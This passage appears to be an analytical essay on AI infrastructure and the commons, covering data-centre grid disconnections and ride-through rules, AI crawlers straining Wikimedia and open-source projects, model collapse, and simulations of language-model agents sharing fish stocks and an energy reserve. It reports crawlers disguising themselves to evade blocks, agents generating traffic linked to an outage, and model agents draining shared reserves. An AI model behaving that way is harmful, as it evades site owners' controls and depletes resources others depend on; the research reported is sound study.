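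Computers are more sensitive, so data centres have backup supplies that take over as soon as the voltage dips. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's grids, describes the main types in *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. Most sites use batteries, which can run the computers until a generator starts if the grid stays down. After a brief dip, these systems usually return the computers to the grid almost immediately. Other sites use a heavy flywheel, which keeps a generator turning while a diesel engine starts. Somebody usually has to switch these sites back to the grid by hand.

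Switching to backup power keeps a data centre's computers running, but it suddenly removes their demand from the grid. Power stations are still producing as much as before, so the surplus pushes the frequency up. Voltage also rises because less power is flowing through the lines.

Some data centres also have a rule that, typically after three voltage dips within a minute, the whole site moves to backup power and stays there until someone reconnects it. Repeated dips can mean that a nearby transformer or cable is failing, in which case disconnecting makes sense. But a utility can cause the same pattern while trying to restore a line. Many faults clear by themselves, so automatic equipment switches the line back on after a short wait. If the fault is still there, the voltage dips again.

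### The Virginia disconnections

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning-protection device failed on a 230,000-volt line. The original fault and the automatic attempts to restore the line caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Each dip lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds and lowered the local voltage to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal.

Data centres accounted for all of the roughly 1,500 megawatts (MW) of demand lost, enough to supply about 375,000 Texas homes at peak demand. The utility's own equipment had disconnected none of it. About 1,260 MW dropped off at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and did not return for hours. NERC attributes most of the loss to the counting rule. The line's restoring equipment and the data centres' controls had each worked as intended, but nobody had designed them to work together.

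The frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 7 per cent above normal, and operators lowered it by switching off equipment that supports it. Neither reached a dangerous level, but NERC warned that engineers had planned the grid to survive the sudden loss of large power stations, not of so much demand.

An event of similar size followed in the same area in February 2025. Then, at 7:56 am on 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure took another 230,000-volt line out of service. According to PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, 2,970 MW of data centres left the grid first, which raised the voltage and pushed a further 1,099 MW onto backup power.

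The two waves add up to 4,069 MW, although PJM gives a total of about 3,800. Its measured demand fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, or nearly 4 per cent. Some sites may have returned before others left. Operators turned down power stations and lowered the voltage. They brought supply and demand back within the required limits in nine minutes, while NERC's standards allow thirty.

The second wave is a more worrying sign than the size of the first, because the first wave caused it, not the fault. Each megawatt that left the grid in the first wave led about 0.37 MW to leave in the second. If that ratio held, later waves would keep shrinking and soon die out. If it reached 1, the waves would stop shrinking, and sites would keep leaving until operators stepped in or few sites were left. The ratio depends on how far the voltage rises and how many sites have settings that respond to the rise, so adding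 more sites with the same settings in the same area would increase the ratio.

In August, PJM reported no significant effect on reliability, but in November, when it was asking for new rules, it wrote that such events had "posed serious threats" to the grid. Both statements can be true, since the operators coped with an event that could have gone worse. PJM already serves about 10,000 MW of large computing sites, so more than a third of that demand dropped off the grid in July. It expects to add as much as 30,000 MW by 2030. Those sites will not all be in northern Virginia, and a dip on one line mainly affects the sites near it.

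Texas has had more frequent but smaller disconnections. Utility Dive reported that ERCOT counted 28 cases since the beginning of 2023 in which a disturbance caused at least 100 MW of computing load to disconnect. Ricardo de Azevedo, chief technology officer of ON.energy, told Webb (2026), in *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*, that losing 2,600 MW at once in West Texas could black out the whole region. ON.energy sells backup systems that can ride through disturbances, so it would gain from stricter rules, but ERCOT also warns of cascading outages.

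### The rules since 2024

NERC's standards did not apply to data centres when it published its review of the first event in January 2025. The review raised the question of whether they should, but did not answer it. On 4 May 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind. It asked grid companies to collect information about data centres' protection settings and study what would happen if the sites disconnected, and gave them until 3 August to respond. NERC (2026) intended the alert as a stopgap while it wrote binding standards.

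Texas acted first. ERCOT began work on the problem in 2023, and the state's Public Utility Commission approved its rules on 9 July 2026, effective 1 August. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) sets out how long a large computing site must stay connected at each voltage. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, had proposed shorter times for the highest and lowest voltages.

| Voltage (% of normal) | Minimum time in the coalition's proposal (seconds) | Minimum time in the final rule (seconds) |
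|---|---|---|
| Above 110, up to 120 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 90 to 110 | no limit | no limit |
| 80 to 90 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 50 to 80 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 35 to 50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Below 35 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

A site may still use its batteries during a deep dip, but it must return to at least 90 per cent of its earlier power draw within two seconds of the voltage recovering, or sooner with some equipment. The rule also bans sites from disconnecting solely because of the number of dips. If a site's equipment makes this unavoidable, the site must be able to stay connected through at least six dips in 90 seconds.

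The July 2024 disturbance consisted of six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than 0.15 seconds, so the Texas rule would have required sites to stay connected. The coalition's proposal would have allowed a site to disconnect after 0.02 seconds wherever the voltage fell below 35 per cent of normal, as it did in part of the affected area.

Enforcement is slow unless the danger is immediate. A site that fails to ride through a disturbance has 90 days to find the cause, 90 more to write a plan and 180 to carry it out. If ERCOT sees an imminent risk, it can order the site off the grid until the owner shows that the problem is solved. Disconnection is probably a stronger threat than a modest fine to a company that earns money by running computers.

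The rule mostly exempts sites that were running, or had met the main conditions for connecting, by 14 November 2025. They can lose the exemption if they make a large enough modification, and ERCOT may ask those that cannot comply to use less power at times. Fishing boats often receive a similar exemption when a fishery closes to newcomers. Both exemptions make the rule easier to pass but leave the existing problem in place.

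In *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC on 16 July to file its first standards by the end of the year, because it wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines". The largest event, the disconnection of the data centres in Virginia, came six days later.

The draft standards that NERC (2026) released for comment dealt with studies before a site connects, the exchange of operating data, and the coordination of protection settings. They passed a final ballot by mid-October, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). They cover sites of 50 MW or more that connect at 100,000 volts or above. An earlier draft set the minimum at 20 MW. The standards do not set minimum voltages or frequencies at which a site must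 stay connected, but PJM expects NERC to set these in 2027.

Without waiting for that, PJM asked FERC on 16 November to approve its own ride-through rules for sites of 50 MW or more, starting on 16 January 2027. New sites would have to comply before connecting. Unlike the Texas rules, PJM's would also apply to existing sites, which would have a year to comply. PJM (2026) believes the July event would have had smaller effects if data centres had already been following the rules.

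| | Texas | NERC's first standards | PJM's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites covered | large computing sites, with most older ones exempt | 50 MW or more, at 100,000 volts or above | 50 MW or more, old and new |
| Sets voltages at which sites must stay connected | yes | no | yes |
| Status in early December 2026 | in force since 1 August | awaiting FERC's decision | awaiting FERC's decision |

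Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reported that NERC and PJM submitted their proposals to FERC in November. Most of the country's existing data centres therefore remain free to disconnect from the grid as they did in July.

### What the operators object to

Some of the industry's objections are about engineering. The Data Center Coalition's *NOGRR Comments* (2026) argue that staying connected while the voltage is too high can ruin power supplies, corrupt stored data and even start fires. ERCOT had wanted sites to tolerate up to 120 per cent of normal voltage for two seconds, but settled on one second. The coalition also pointed out that cooling equipment behaves differently from computers, and the final rule lets cooling switch off in the deepest voltage dips. The coalition asked ERCOT to raise the limit on the current a site may draw during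 a disturbance from 125 to 150 per cent of its normal maximum. The final rule does so, but only for up to half a second.

The coalition also defended the counting rule. It argued that a site that could not count dips might have to react to a single one, and might then leave the grid more often. It asked for an exception for schemes that account for a utility's attempts to restore a line. This exception would have addressed the cause of the 2024 event, provided that utilities told data centres how their equipment behaves.

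Other objections concern cost and authority. The Texas Blockchain Council, which represents cryptocurrency miners, expects its members to pay between $500,000 and $1 million for each megawatt they use, Webb reports. It has put the cost of dedicated batteries at more than $1.6 million per megawatt. At these rates, a 100 MW site would pay from $50 million to over $160 million. These figures come from opponents of the rule and may not apply to AI data centres, many of which already have large battery systems. Supporters of the data-centre industry have also cited billions of dollars in costs and years of redesign, according to E&E News' *Texas advances major grid rules for data centers*.

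The coalition and a group of industrial power users argue that the Texas legislature never gave ERCOT authority over ordinary electricity customers. The commission's staff replied that the commission could delegate its own authority to ERCOT. Opponents have raised the possibility of a lawsuit. The coalition added that reliability is ultimately the job of utilities, grid operators and regulators. That fairly describes how the system worked when customers were small, but it gives a 1,000 MW customer little responsibility for what happens when it disconnects.

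### Why reasonable settings caused a shared problem

Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services writing in a personal capacity, said in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that "no individual setting was wrong." Engineers chose the settings when data centres were too small to noticeably affect the grid. Switching to batteries cost the owner almost nothing, while losing a rack of computers was very expensive. Companies then copied the same designs across campuses, so the sites tend to react to the same dip at the same time.

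This differs from Hardin's pasture, where every extra animal eats some grass. A single 30 MW site that disconnects from a 100,000 MW grid does almost no harm, but a hundred such sites do if they disconnect together. The early designers were therefore not harming anyone else. The problem appeared as the industry grew, and the owners had little reason to change settings that still worked well for them.

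An invented example shows how weak that reason is. Suppose that switching to backup power during a dip spares a site a 1-in-1,000 chance of a failure costing $10 million, which makes the switch worth $10,000 to the owner. Suppose also that, when many other sites are disconnecting from the grid, one more departure raises the chance of a regional blackout by 1 in 10,000, and that a blackout would cost the region $1 billion. The expected damage from that departure is $100,000, ten times what the owner gains.

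If the site had only batteries, which run down quickly, it too would lose $10 million in a blackout. Its cost share would be 1 per cent of the damage, or $1,000, so leaving would still pay. With diesel generators that would carry it through nine blackouts out of ten, its expected loss in a blackout would fall to $1 million, and its cost share to 0.1 per cent, or $100. The generators would barely change the harm the site does to others, but they would remove most of its own expected loss.

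Backup power partly frees a data centre from depending on the grid. The data centre hardly needs the grid during the seconds and hours that matter in a disturbance, but it cannot run on diesel forever, and over months it needs the grid as much as any factory does. Anyone who argues that AI will protect the grid because it cannot run without it therefore has to specify the period. The argument also becomes weaker as sites add their own generators or power stations, well before anything like self-sufficient AI exists.

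NERC had publicly explained the danger, including the counting rule, eighteen months before the July 2026 event, yet more than twice as much demand dropped off the grid as in 2024. Owners may have had too little to gain from making changes, or too little time. Savalia notes that a site can correct some settings with simple tuning, but others need new software from the manufacturer or a redesign that takes years. He also asks utilities to publish their automatic line-restoration sequences, since data centres cannot adapt to sequences they don't know. Missing information and the time needed to change equipment probably explain part of the delay, but not why the industry asked Texas for looser limits in the spring of 2026.

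A site that changed its settings would also expose its own customers to some extra risk that its competitors avoided, and the grid would be no safer unless many other sites did the same. A rule that applies to every site removes that disadvantage. Wind and solar farms, whose electronics also used to disconnect them during minor disturbances, went through the same stages. PJM adopted voluntary guidelines for them in 2019, and Savalia reports that they ended up under mandatory standards.

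The Texas rule has some of the features that Ostrom found in lasting institutions. Data-centre companies took part in drafting it and won several changes, and a committee of industry representatives recommended it with only two votes against, from a gas company and a steelmaker. That participation slowed the process, and the rule took effect about three years after ERCOT began work on the problem.

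Companies and their engineers, not AI models, chose the settings in these events. Some of the Texas sites mined cryptocurrency, and the published figures do not show how much of the demand that disconnected in Virginia was running AI. The events are therefore evidence about the firms that build and supply AI's infrastructure. Experiments in which AI agents draw on a simulated energy reserve test the models' behaviour more directly. However, an AI that controlled a data centre and was told only to keep its computers running would have the same incentives as the engineers.

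### Data centres that support the grid

Data centres can also help the grid, sometimes by suddenly cutting their demand, which is what caused trouble in Virginia. A sudden cut is useful when a power station fails and supply runs short. The Texas rule allows for this by excusing a site from staying connected if it has agreed to provide a service that requires it to cut demand when the frequency moves too far. In Virginia the grid had lost a line, not a power station, so the drop in demand created an imbalance.

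Data centre operators have a growing reason to offer this kind of help. FERC has told six grid operators to justify or reform how they connect large customers, including what they offer to those willing to cut their use. Howland (2026) reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* that some of the plans filed in November concentrate on flexible demand. Savalia considers flexibility the fastest way for a new data centre to get power, and argues that it requires the same batteries and controls as riding through a dip. He also doubts that grid operators will trust the industry to cut its demand on request after it shed 3,000 MW without being asked.

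Planners can reward good behaviour in a similar way. Under ERCOT's guidance, planners should assume that a data centre with unknown settings will leave the grid during a fairly mild dip and not come back. An owner who documents that the site can do better gets a more favourable assumption in the study, so sharing the information benefits the owner as well as the grid.

The Data Center Coalition says that its members are developing and adopting technology that responds better to disturbances. Cooper (2026) reports in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* that the first sites built to the Texas standard are about to start operating. Cooper is the chief executive of ON.energy and so has equipment to sell, but working sites would be good evidence against the claim that compliance is impractical. They would be weaker evidence of voluntary restraint, because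 Texas now requires new sites to meet the standard. Much of the flexible demand on offer is also given in exchange for an earlier connection or a payment. As with the cheap cotton seed in China, the grid benefits for as long as the helpful choice is also profitable.

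## AI companies, the open web and open-source software

AI companies depend on other people's work as well as on the grid. They train language models on text from the public web and build their products with open-source software, which anyone may use, copy and change for free. Volunteers write and maintain much of both.

Every download uses some of a website's bandwidth, and every question or bug report uses somebody's time. AI companies and their customers can exhaust both. The text and code themselves are not a commons in Hardin's sense, because copying an article or a program leaves just as much for everyone else.

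### Crawlers and server costs

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, also hosts Wikimedia Commons, a library of 144 million images and other files. The bandwidth used to download its multimedia files grew by 50 per cent between January 2024 and April 2025, according to *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025). Most of the growth came from crawlers (programs that download web pages automatically) collecting images for AI models.

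Crawlers also cost Wikimedia more per page than people do. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages in data centres close to readers, but crawlers also fetch rarely visited pages, which have to come from a core data centre. Bots made about 35 per cent of page views but at least 65 per cent of the most expensive requests, so a bot's page view was roughly three and a half times as likely to be expensive as a person's.

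Wikimedia plans for surges in traffic, but crawlers had taken some of its spare capacity by December 2024, when Jimmy Carter died and many people played a long video of one of his presidential debates. Network traffic doubled, and some of Wikimedia's connections filled up for about an hour, which some readers noticed.

Wikimedia may share the blame. A Wikipedia editor commenting on the article pointed out that the foundation had offered no public bulk download of Commons files for over a decade, so even a considerate company had no better way to get them. Wikipedia's text is available in bulk, and the programmer Simon Willison (2025) saw "really no excuse" for crawling it. Mueller replied to the editor that crawlers were also taking material available in bulk, and that companies probably prefer one tool that works on every site. Using one tool saves each company some programming, but Wikimedia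 pays for the resulting traffic.

The foundation now asks crawlers to download media files at no more than 25 megabits a second. At that speed, a company could collect about 100 terabytes a year. Copying all of Commons would take nearly six years if its files average 4 megabytes, so a company that wants a full copy has a strong reason to ignore the limit.

In October 2026, Wikimedia reported that OpenAI agents had sent millions of requests to its servers and hundreds of thousands of queries to the search service for Wikidata, its database of facts. Wikimedia thinks this traffic may have contributed to an outage in May, when half of outside queries timed out and six servers supplied data more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026).

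Many websites publish a file called robots.txt that tells crawlers which pages to avoid, but obeying it is voluntary. Creative Collaboration's *AI bots strain Wikimedia as bandwidth surges 50%* (2025) describes how some AI crawlers ignore it, pretend to be ordinary browsers or switch between home internet addresses to avoid blocks. Small open-source projects are less able to absorb the extra traffic. Drew DeVault, who founded the code-hosting service SourceHut, wrote in March 2025 that crawlers were taking up 20 to 100 per cent of his working time each week. When Read the Docs, which hosts software manuals, blocked AI crawlers in 2024, its download traffic fell by three-quarters.

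These accounts come from sites that had trouble, so they do not show how most crawlers behave. In the fishing model, fleets kept their agreement because each could see when another had cheated. A website often cannot tell when a company has cheated, because a disguised crawler is hard to trace.

### Fewer questions and fewer readers

Chatbots can also lead people to contribute less. On Stack Overflow, programmers ask and answer questions in public, which makes its archive useful for training AI. In 2024, Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs published a study of what happened there after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

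The study compared Stack Overflow with its Russian and Chinese counterparts, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less capable. It estimated ChatGPT's effect by subtracting the change on these sites from the change on Stack Overflow. For example, if posts fell by 30 per cent on Stack Overflow and 5 per cent elsewhere, the estimated effect would be a fall of about 25 percentage points. This method works only if Stack Overflow would have followed the same trend as the other sites without ChatGPT.

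Activity fell by an estimated 25 per cent or so within six months. An earlier version, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), estimated a 16 per cent fall in weekly posts. Experienced users cut back about as much as beginners, and the average quality of posts did not change, so ChatGPT was replacing more than repetitive or poor questions. It was a better substitute for public posts about programming languages with more training data, so discussion moved into private chats most easily for the languages that people had discussed most in public.

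Two other studies broadly agree. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) found that the number of questions with an accepted answer fell by 26 per cent, from 212,775 to 157,187, although it compared only the periods before and after the release. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports that Burtch and colleagues found fewer questions on Stack Overflow but no effect on Reddit. Perhaps chatbots mainly draw people away from sites they visit only for answers. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) notes that Stack Overflow's traffic has continued to decline sharply.

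People who ask a chatbot presumably gain, since it answers at once. But the answer is not added to a public archive where other people, or the developers of later models, can find it. The company that runs the chatbot receives the conversation and may be able to train on it. A company with many users can therefore gain an advantage over its rivals while the archive they all used stops growing.

Wikipedia has lost a smaller share of its readers. In October 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views had fallen by about 8 per cent in a year, excluding bots that had passed as people. It blamed AI-written answers and the growing use of social media to find information. A University of Washington paper estimated that AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above its search results, cut visits to Wikipedia from search engines by about 5 per cent. *What Wikipedia Reveals About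 AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes the measure. Wikipedia recruits its editors and donors from among its readers, so a lasting decline could eventually affect the articles too.

### Bug reports to curl

The curl project maintains a free program for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. In 2019 it began paying for reports of security flaws. The scheme uncovered 87 confirmed vulnerabilities for a little over $100,000.

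More than 15 per cent of the reports sent to the project used to identify a real vulnerability. In 2025 that share fell below 5 per cent, as people submitted convincing reports of flaws that an AI had invented. A sender could produce a report in minutes and hope for a reward, while the maintainers might spend hours disproving it. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

The reports then became much better but also more numerous. By April, they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15 to 16 per cent identified real vulnerabilities, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a post on the blog of curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg. He told etn.se, in *New problem*, that the reports improved mainly because of better tools, so ending the rewards may have contributed little.

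False reports wasted time, but the maintainers can't ignore accurate ones. Stenberg explains in *ignore the slop* (2026) that leaving a real vulnerability unfixed because an AI found it would put users at risk. In October, after a stretch with about ten new reports a day, curl began handling all but the most serious ones in public. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg hopes this will spread the work among more people and accepts that it gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw. The project also limited each contributor to two open code submissions at a time. Stenberg's weekly report of 24 October 2026 attributes the limit to a steep rise in AI-assisted submissions, some from people who did not seem to understand their own changes.

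Even help from an AI company can add to maintainers' work. In late October, the curl project signed up for a free Anthropic service that scans open-source code for vulnerabilities, and on 5 November it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs. The remaining report recommended a change that would have created the flaw it described. He still considers the reports high in quality, except that they tended to label bugs as vulnerabilities. Nearly two weeks later, eleven of the bugs still needed fixing. AI had made them easy to find, but people still had to do most of the work of fixing them.

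### A model of open source without visitors

Many maintainers earn something from the attention their software attracts. Visitors to a project's website may hire its developer or buy a paid version. In "vibe coding", an AI agent chooses and combines software packages, and the agent's user may never learn which ones. Koren and colleagues built an economic model of how this affects open-source software.

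In their model, developers pay the cost of writing a package before they know how good it will be. Once they know, they publish it if the reward from users covers the cost of documenting and maintaining it. Developers keep starting new packages until the expected reward only just covers the cost of writing one. Each published package also makes later software cheaper to write.

Now let a share *v* of all use go through AI agents. This has two effects:

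average usefulness of a package is multiplied by (1 − *v*)^(−1/*θ*)

reward per user is multiplied by (1 − *v*)

The parameter *θ* measures how readily people switch between using a package directly and through AI. The second line assumes that only direct users reward the maintainer. The number of published packages is proportional to the reward per user divided by the cost of publishing and maintaining a package, so it also falls to 1 − *v* of its former level.

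With *v* at 70 per cent, *θ* at 3 and the paper's preferred values for the rest, the formulas give the following changes.

| | Only developers use AI | Users also reach packages through AI |
|---|---|---|
| Packages written | +16% | −74% |
| Packages published | no change | −70% |
| Average quality of published packages | +5% | −5% |
| Benefit to users | +5% | −36% |

In the last column, AI makes each package about 49 per cent more useful, but users have far fewer packages to choose from. The loss of choice alone cuts their benefit by 55 per cent, which outweighs the gain.

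The result depends most on the assumption that people who use AI give maintainers nothing. If these users contributed at least 84 per cent as much as direct users, the number of people writing packages would not fall. The same would hold if maintainers got at least 84 per cent of their income from sources that do not depend on how people use the software, such as grants and company contracts. Organisations already contribute an estimated $7.7 billion a year to open-source software, mostly in employees' time.

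The size of the loss also depends on how much users value choice. The model's figure for how easily one package can replace another, 1.5, comes from a study of video games. Raising it to 2.5 with everything else unchanged reduces the loss to users from 36 to 9 per cent. Koren and colleagues think packages are harder to replace than games, which would make the loss larger. If people switched between packages more easily than between direct and AI use, users would be better off even with fewer packages.

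The model may also understate how much AI reduces the cost of writing software. At these settings the cost falls by only about 12 per cent, because people still do most of the work. But making software cheaper to write would not by itself restore the number of published packages, which depends on the cost of publishing and maintaining them. If AI cut that cost by 70 per cent, the saving would offset the whole loss of reward, but at curl AI has so far increased the work of maintenance.

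Tailwind CSS, a free toolkit for designing websites, is the paper's clearest real example. Its creator said that visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40 per cent since early 2023 and revenue by nearly 80 per cent, although more people than ever were using it. Tailwind is unusually exposed to a fall in visits because it finds many of its customers through its documentation. Stenberg's income depends less on visitors because it comes from support contracts.

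### Training on AI-written text

AI companies would have a strong reason to protect human writing if their models could not improve without it. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues gave an early warning that this might be the case. They trained a small language model on text from Wikipedia, then trained each successive model on the output of the one before. By the ninth generation, a prompt about church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits. They called this deterioration "model collapse".

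When AI models learn from the output of earlier models, rare content disappears first. Suppose that one word in 1,000 is "heron" and the next model learns from a sample of 1,000 words. There is a 37 per cent chance that the sample contains no "heron", in which case the model cannot reproduce the word in the text that later models learn from.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that developers keep their old data. In a simple case they could solve exactly, the error after ten generations was ten times the original if each generation's data replaced the previous generation's. If the new data was added to the old, the error was about 1.55 times the original, and it never rose above 1.64 times however many generations followed. They found the same difference in experiments with language and image models. Shumailov's group had also found much less damage when it kept a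 tenth of the original data.

Work published in 2025 qualified both results. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues showed, in simplified models, that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 language models and found that the effect depends on the kind of synthetic text. With a large amount of data, a mixture of one-third reworded web text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same accuracy five to ten times faster than web text alone. Training only on AI-written text in the style of a textbook gave worse results.

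Developers cannot always tell AI-written text from human-written text. Stack Overflow banned answers from ChatGPT within a week of its release, but *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) describes how words typical of AI spread across Stack Overflow's parent network. Some people may have picked up the words and used them in their own writing.

Synthetic data has reduced AI companies' need for new human text more than their need for existing text. To train its Kimi K2 model in 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot had an AI reword texts instead of repeating them. In a test, the model answered 28.9 per cent of factual questions correctly after training on ten rewordings, compared with 23.8 per cent after training on the original ten times. The facts in the rewordings still came from the original. Models can also learn mathematics and programming by trying problems whose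 answers a computer can check, but they are usually trained on human writing first.

Keeping the original data prevents model collapse, but it also gives an AI company less reason to protect the source. A company that has already copied Stack Overflow can keep using its copy if the site closes. It would lose only future answers, such as those about programming languages that do not exist yet, and might replace some of them with manuals, its users' conversations and tests of the code.

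### Payments, blocks and donations

AI companies have begun to pay for some of the content they take from websites. Wikimedia now charges companies such as Google and Meta for access to its articles, and slows certain scrapers, according to *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026). In 2024, Google agreed to pay Reddit a reported $60 million a year, and OpenAI signed an agreement with Stack Overflow. The money goes to the sites, and the people who wrote the posts get none of it directly. When some Stack Overflow users tried to remove their answers in protest, the site suspended their accounts.

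Companies had relied on these sites for years before paying for them, and Reddit and Stack Overflow had announced in 2023 that they would start charging. So the threat of losing access probably did more than dependence to bring about the deals. Lawsuits have also led to payments, such as the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors in 2025 to settle a case over pirated books. The judge had ruled that training on the books was lawful but building a library of pirated copies was not, so the case gave companies a reason to obtain books legally, though not to support future authors.

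Cloudflare carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites. In July 2025 it began blocking AI crawlers on new sites unless the owner allowed them, and testing a system that lets sites charge crawlers for each page. According to its figures for June 2025, Google's crawler fetched about 14 pages for every visitor Google sent to a website. The ratio was about 1,700 for OpenAI and 73,000 for Anthropic. Cloudflare sells protection against crawlers, and its count misses some visitors who arrive from apps, but that undercount could hardly explain such large differences.

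Technical standards would do more to help honest crawlers than to stop dishonest ones. The IETF, which develops many of the internet's standards, has discussed a draft of good practices for crawlers. A related proposal would let a crawler prove who runs it, so that websites could admit the crawlers they trust and block the rest. Both depend on websites to block crawlers that do not cooperate.

Dependence seems to have played a larger part in donations to open-source security. In March 2026, a group that included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI gave $12.5 million to security work at the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. In April, Anthropic announced another $4 million for open-source security and, as Stenberg notes in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, offered projects access to its latest model through the Linux Foundation. No court or block forced the companies to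 give. They use this software, although the gifts also advertise their models and help with extra work that AI tools have caused. The $12.5 million is about a sixth of 1 per cent of what organisations are thought to contribute to open-source software each year.

Dependence led Anthropic to take over software it needed. Its coding agent, Claude Code, runs on an open-source program called Bun, and in December 2025 Anthropic bought the company that makes Bun. If Bun had failed, Anthropic would have suffered an unusually large share of the damage.

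## Groups of AI agents sharing a simulated resource

People made most of the choices that strained the grid and the web, but researchers have also let language models manage a shared resource, in simulations much like the games that students and herders played. A program gives each model its goal and situation, and the model responds with an action, such as catching a certain number of fish. Researchers call a model used this way an agent.

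### Five agents and a lake

Much of this work builds on GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five agents, all running on the same model, share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they privately choose their catches, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tonnes. If fewer than 5 tonnes are left, the lake collapses permanently. A run lasts at most 12 months. Two other versions replace the lake with a pasture or a river that factories pollute, but use the same arithmetic.

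If each agent takes 10 tonnes a month, the lake refills every time and each agent ends the year with 120 tonnes. If they empty the lake in the first month, each gets 20 tonnes, so even a group of entirely selfish agents would prefer the first outcome.

Eight of the 13 models in the main comparison exhausted the resource within two months on average. GPT-4o, the best of the 13, made it last the full year in 53 per cent of runs. When a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined four established GPT-4o agents, that figure fell to 33 per cent, though in some runs the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

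Piatti and colleagues suspected that the agents failed to work out what would happen if everyone acted as they did. They added one sentence to each agent's memory, stating how much everyone could take before the resource began to shrink. The resource then lasted four months longer on average. A replication, *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, largely reproduced the original results.

Those models are long out of date, and newer scores are hard to compare with theirs because later studies changed the rules. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, ran eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, on a version of the lake where each agent needs seven tonnes a month to stay in the game. The lake and at least one agent lasted the year in 72.5 per cent of runs. GPT-4o's lower score of 53 per cent also includes the pasture and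 the river, which models found harder.

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave four agents a similar pool and found that GPT-5 and o3 preserved it in every run. GPT-4o and the much smaller GPT-4o mini did too, so the rules probably explain much of the success. Borah's agents also earned money from whatever they left in the pool, so they gave up less by taking less.

People seem to do better at such games than language models do. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) describes a simulation in which groups pick apples from shared trees. Human groups typically finished with trees and apples left, whether or not they could talk, while groups of language models tended to use up everything.

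### A reserve that the agents themselves needed

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the claim that AI will protect what it depends on. Four copies of one model each manage an electricity supply. Each agent needs 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) every night and has 7.25 kWh to spare every day, which it can store in its own battery or give to a shared reserve. If all four store everything, each is 2.75 kWh short every night, and the group is 11 kWh short. An agent can request the difference from the reserve or reduce its own demand. If the reserve cannot supply enough, the agent has to buy from the utility grid.

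The instructions told each agent to keep its own service running throughout the run. They warned that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity for the whole group, but they did not ask the agents to preserve it. Each agent could see how full the reserve was and how much energy would flow in. It could not communicate with the others or see what they had taken before.

The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and starts half full, the level at which it replenishes fastest, like a fish stock. The researchers varied only the speed of replenishment and ran each condition ten times per model, with each run lasting 24 rounds. The last three columns show how far the reserve was below its most productive level on average.

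| Fastest possible replenishment (kWh a round) | Group's shortfall (kWh a round) | GPT-5.4 Mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 | 11 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11.00 | 11 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10.00 | 11 | 13% | 24% | 36% |
| 9.17 | 11 | 39% | 46% | 58% |

All three models preserved the reserve when it could meet their needs and drained it when it could not. Yet even in the last row, the group exceeded the limit by only 1.83 kWh a round. Ignoring wear on the reserve, the agents could have closed the gap if each had used 0.46 kWh less, under 5 per cent of its nightly demand.

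Small excesses matter because a depleted reserve replenishes more slowly. If all four agents always asked for their full 2.75 kWh, the reserve would lose 1.8 kWh in the first round and 6.6 kWh in the ninth, and would be empty in the tenth. In the actual runs, the agents depleted it more slowly. Over the first 12 rounds, their requests averaged between 1.04 and 1.48 times the fastest possible replenishment. Between rounds 5 and 7, the average reserve fell below the level at which it replenishes fastest. In 29 of the 30 runs, the reserve became practically empty, on average in round 14 for Grok, 17 for Gemini and 20 for GPT.

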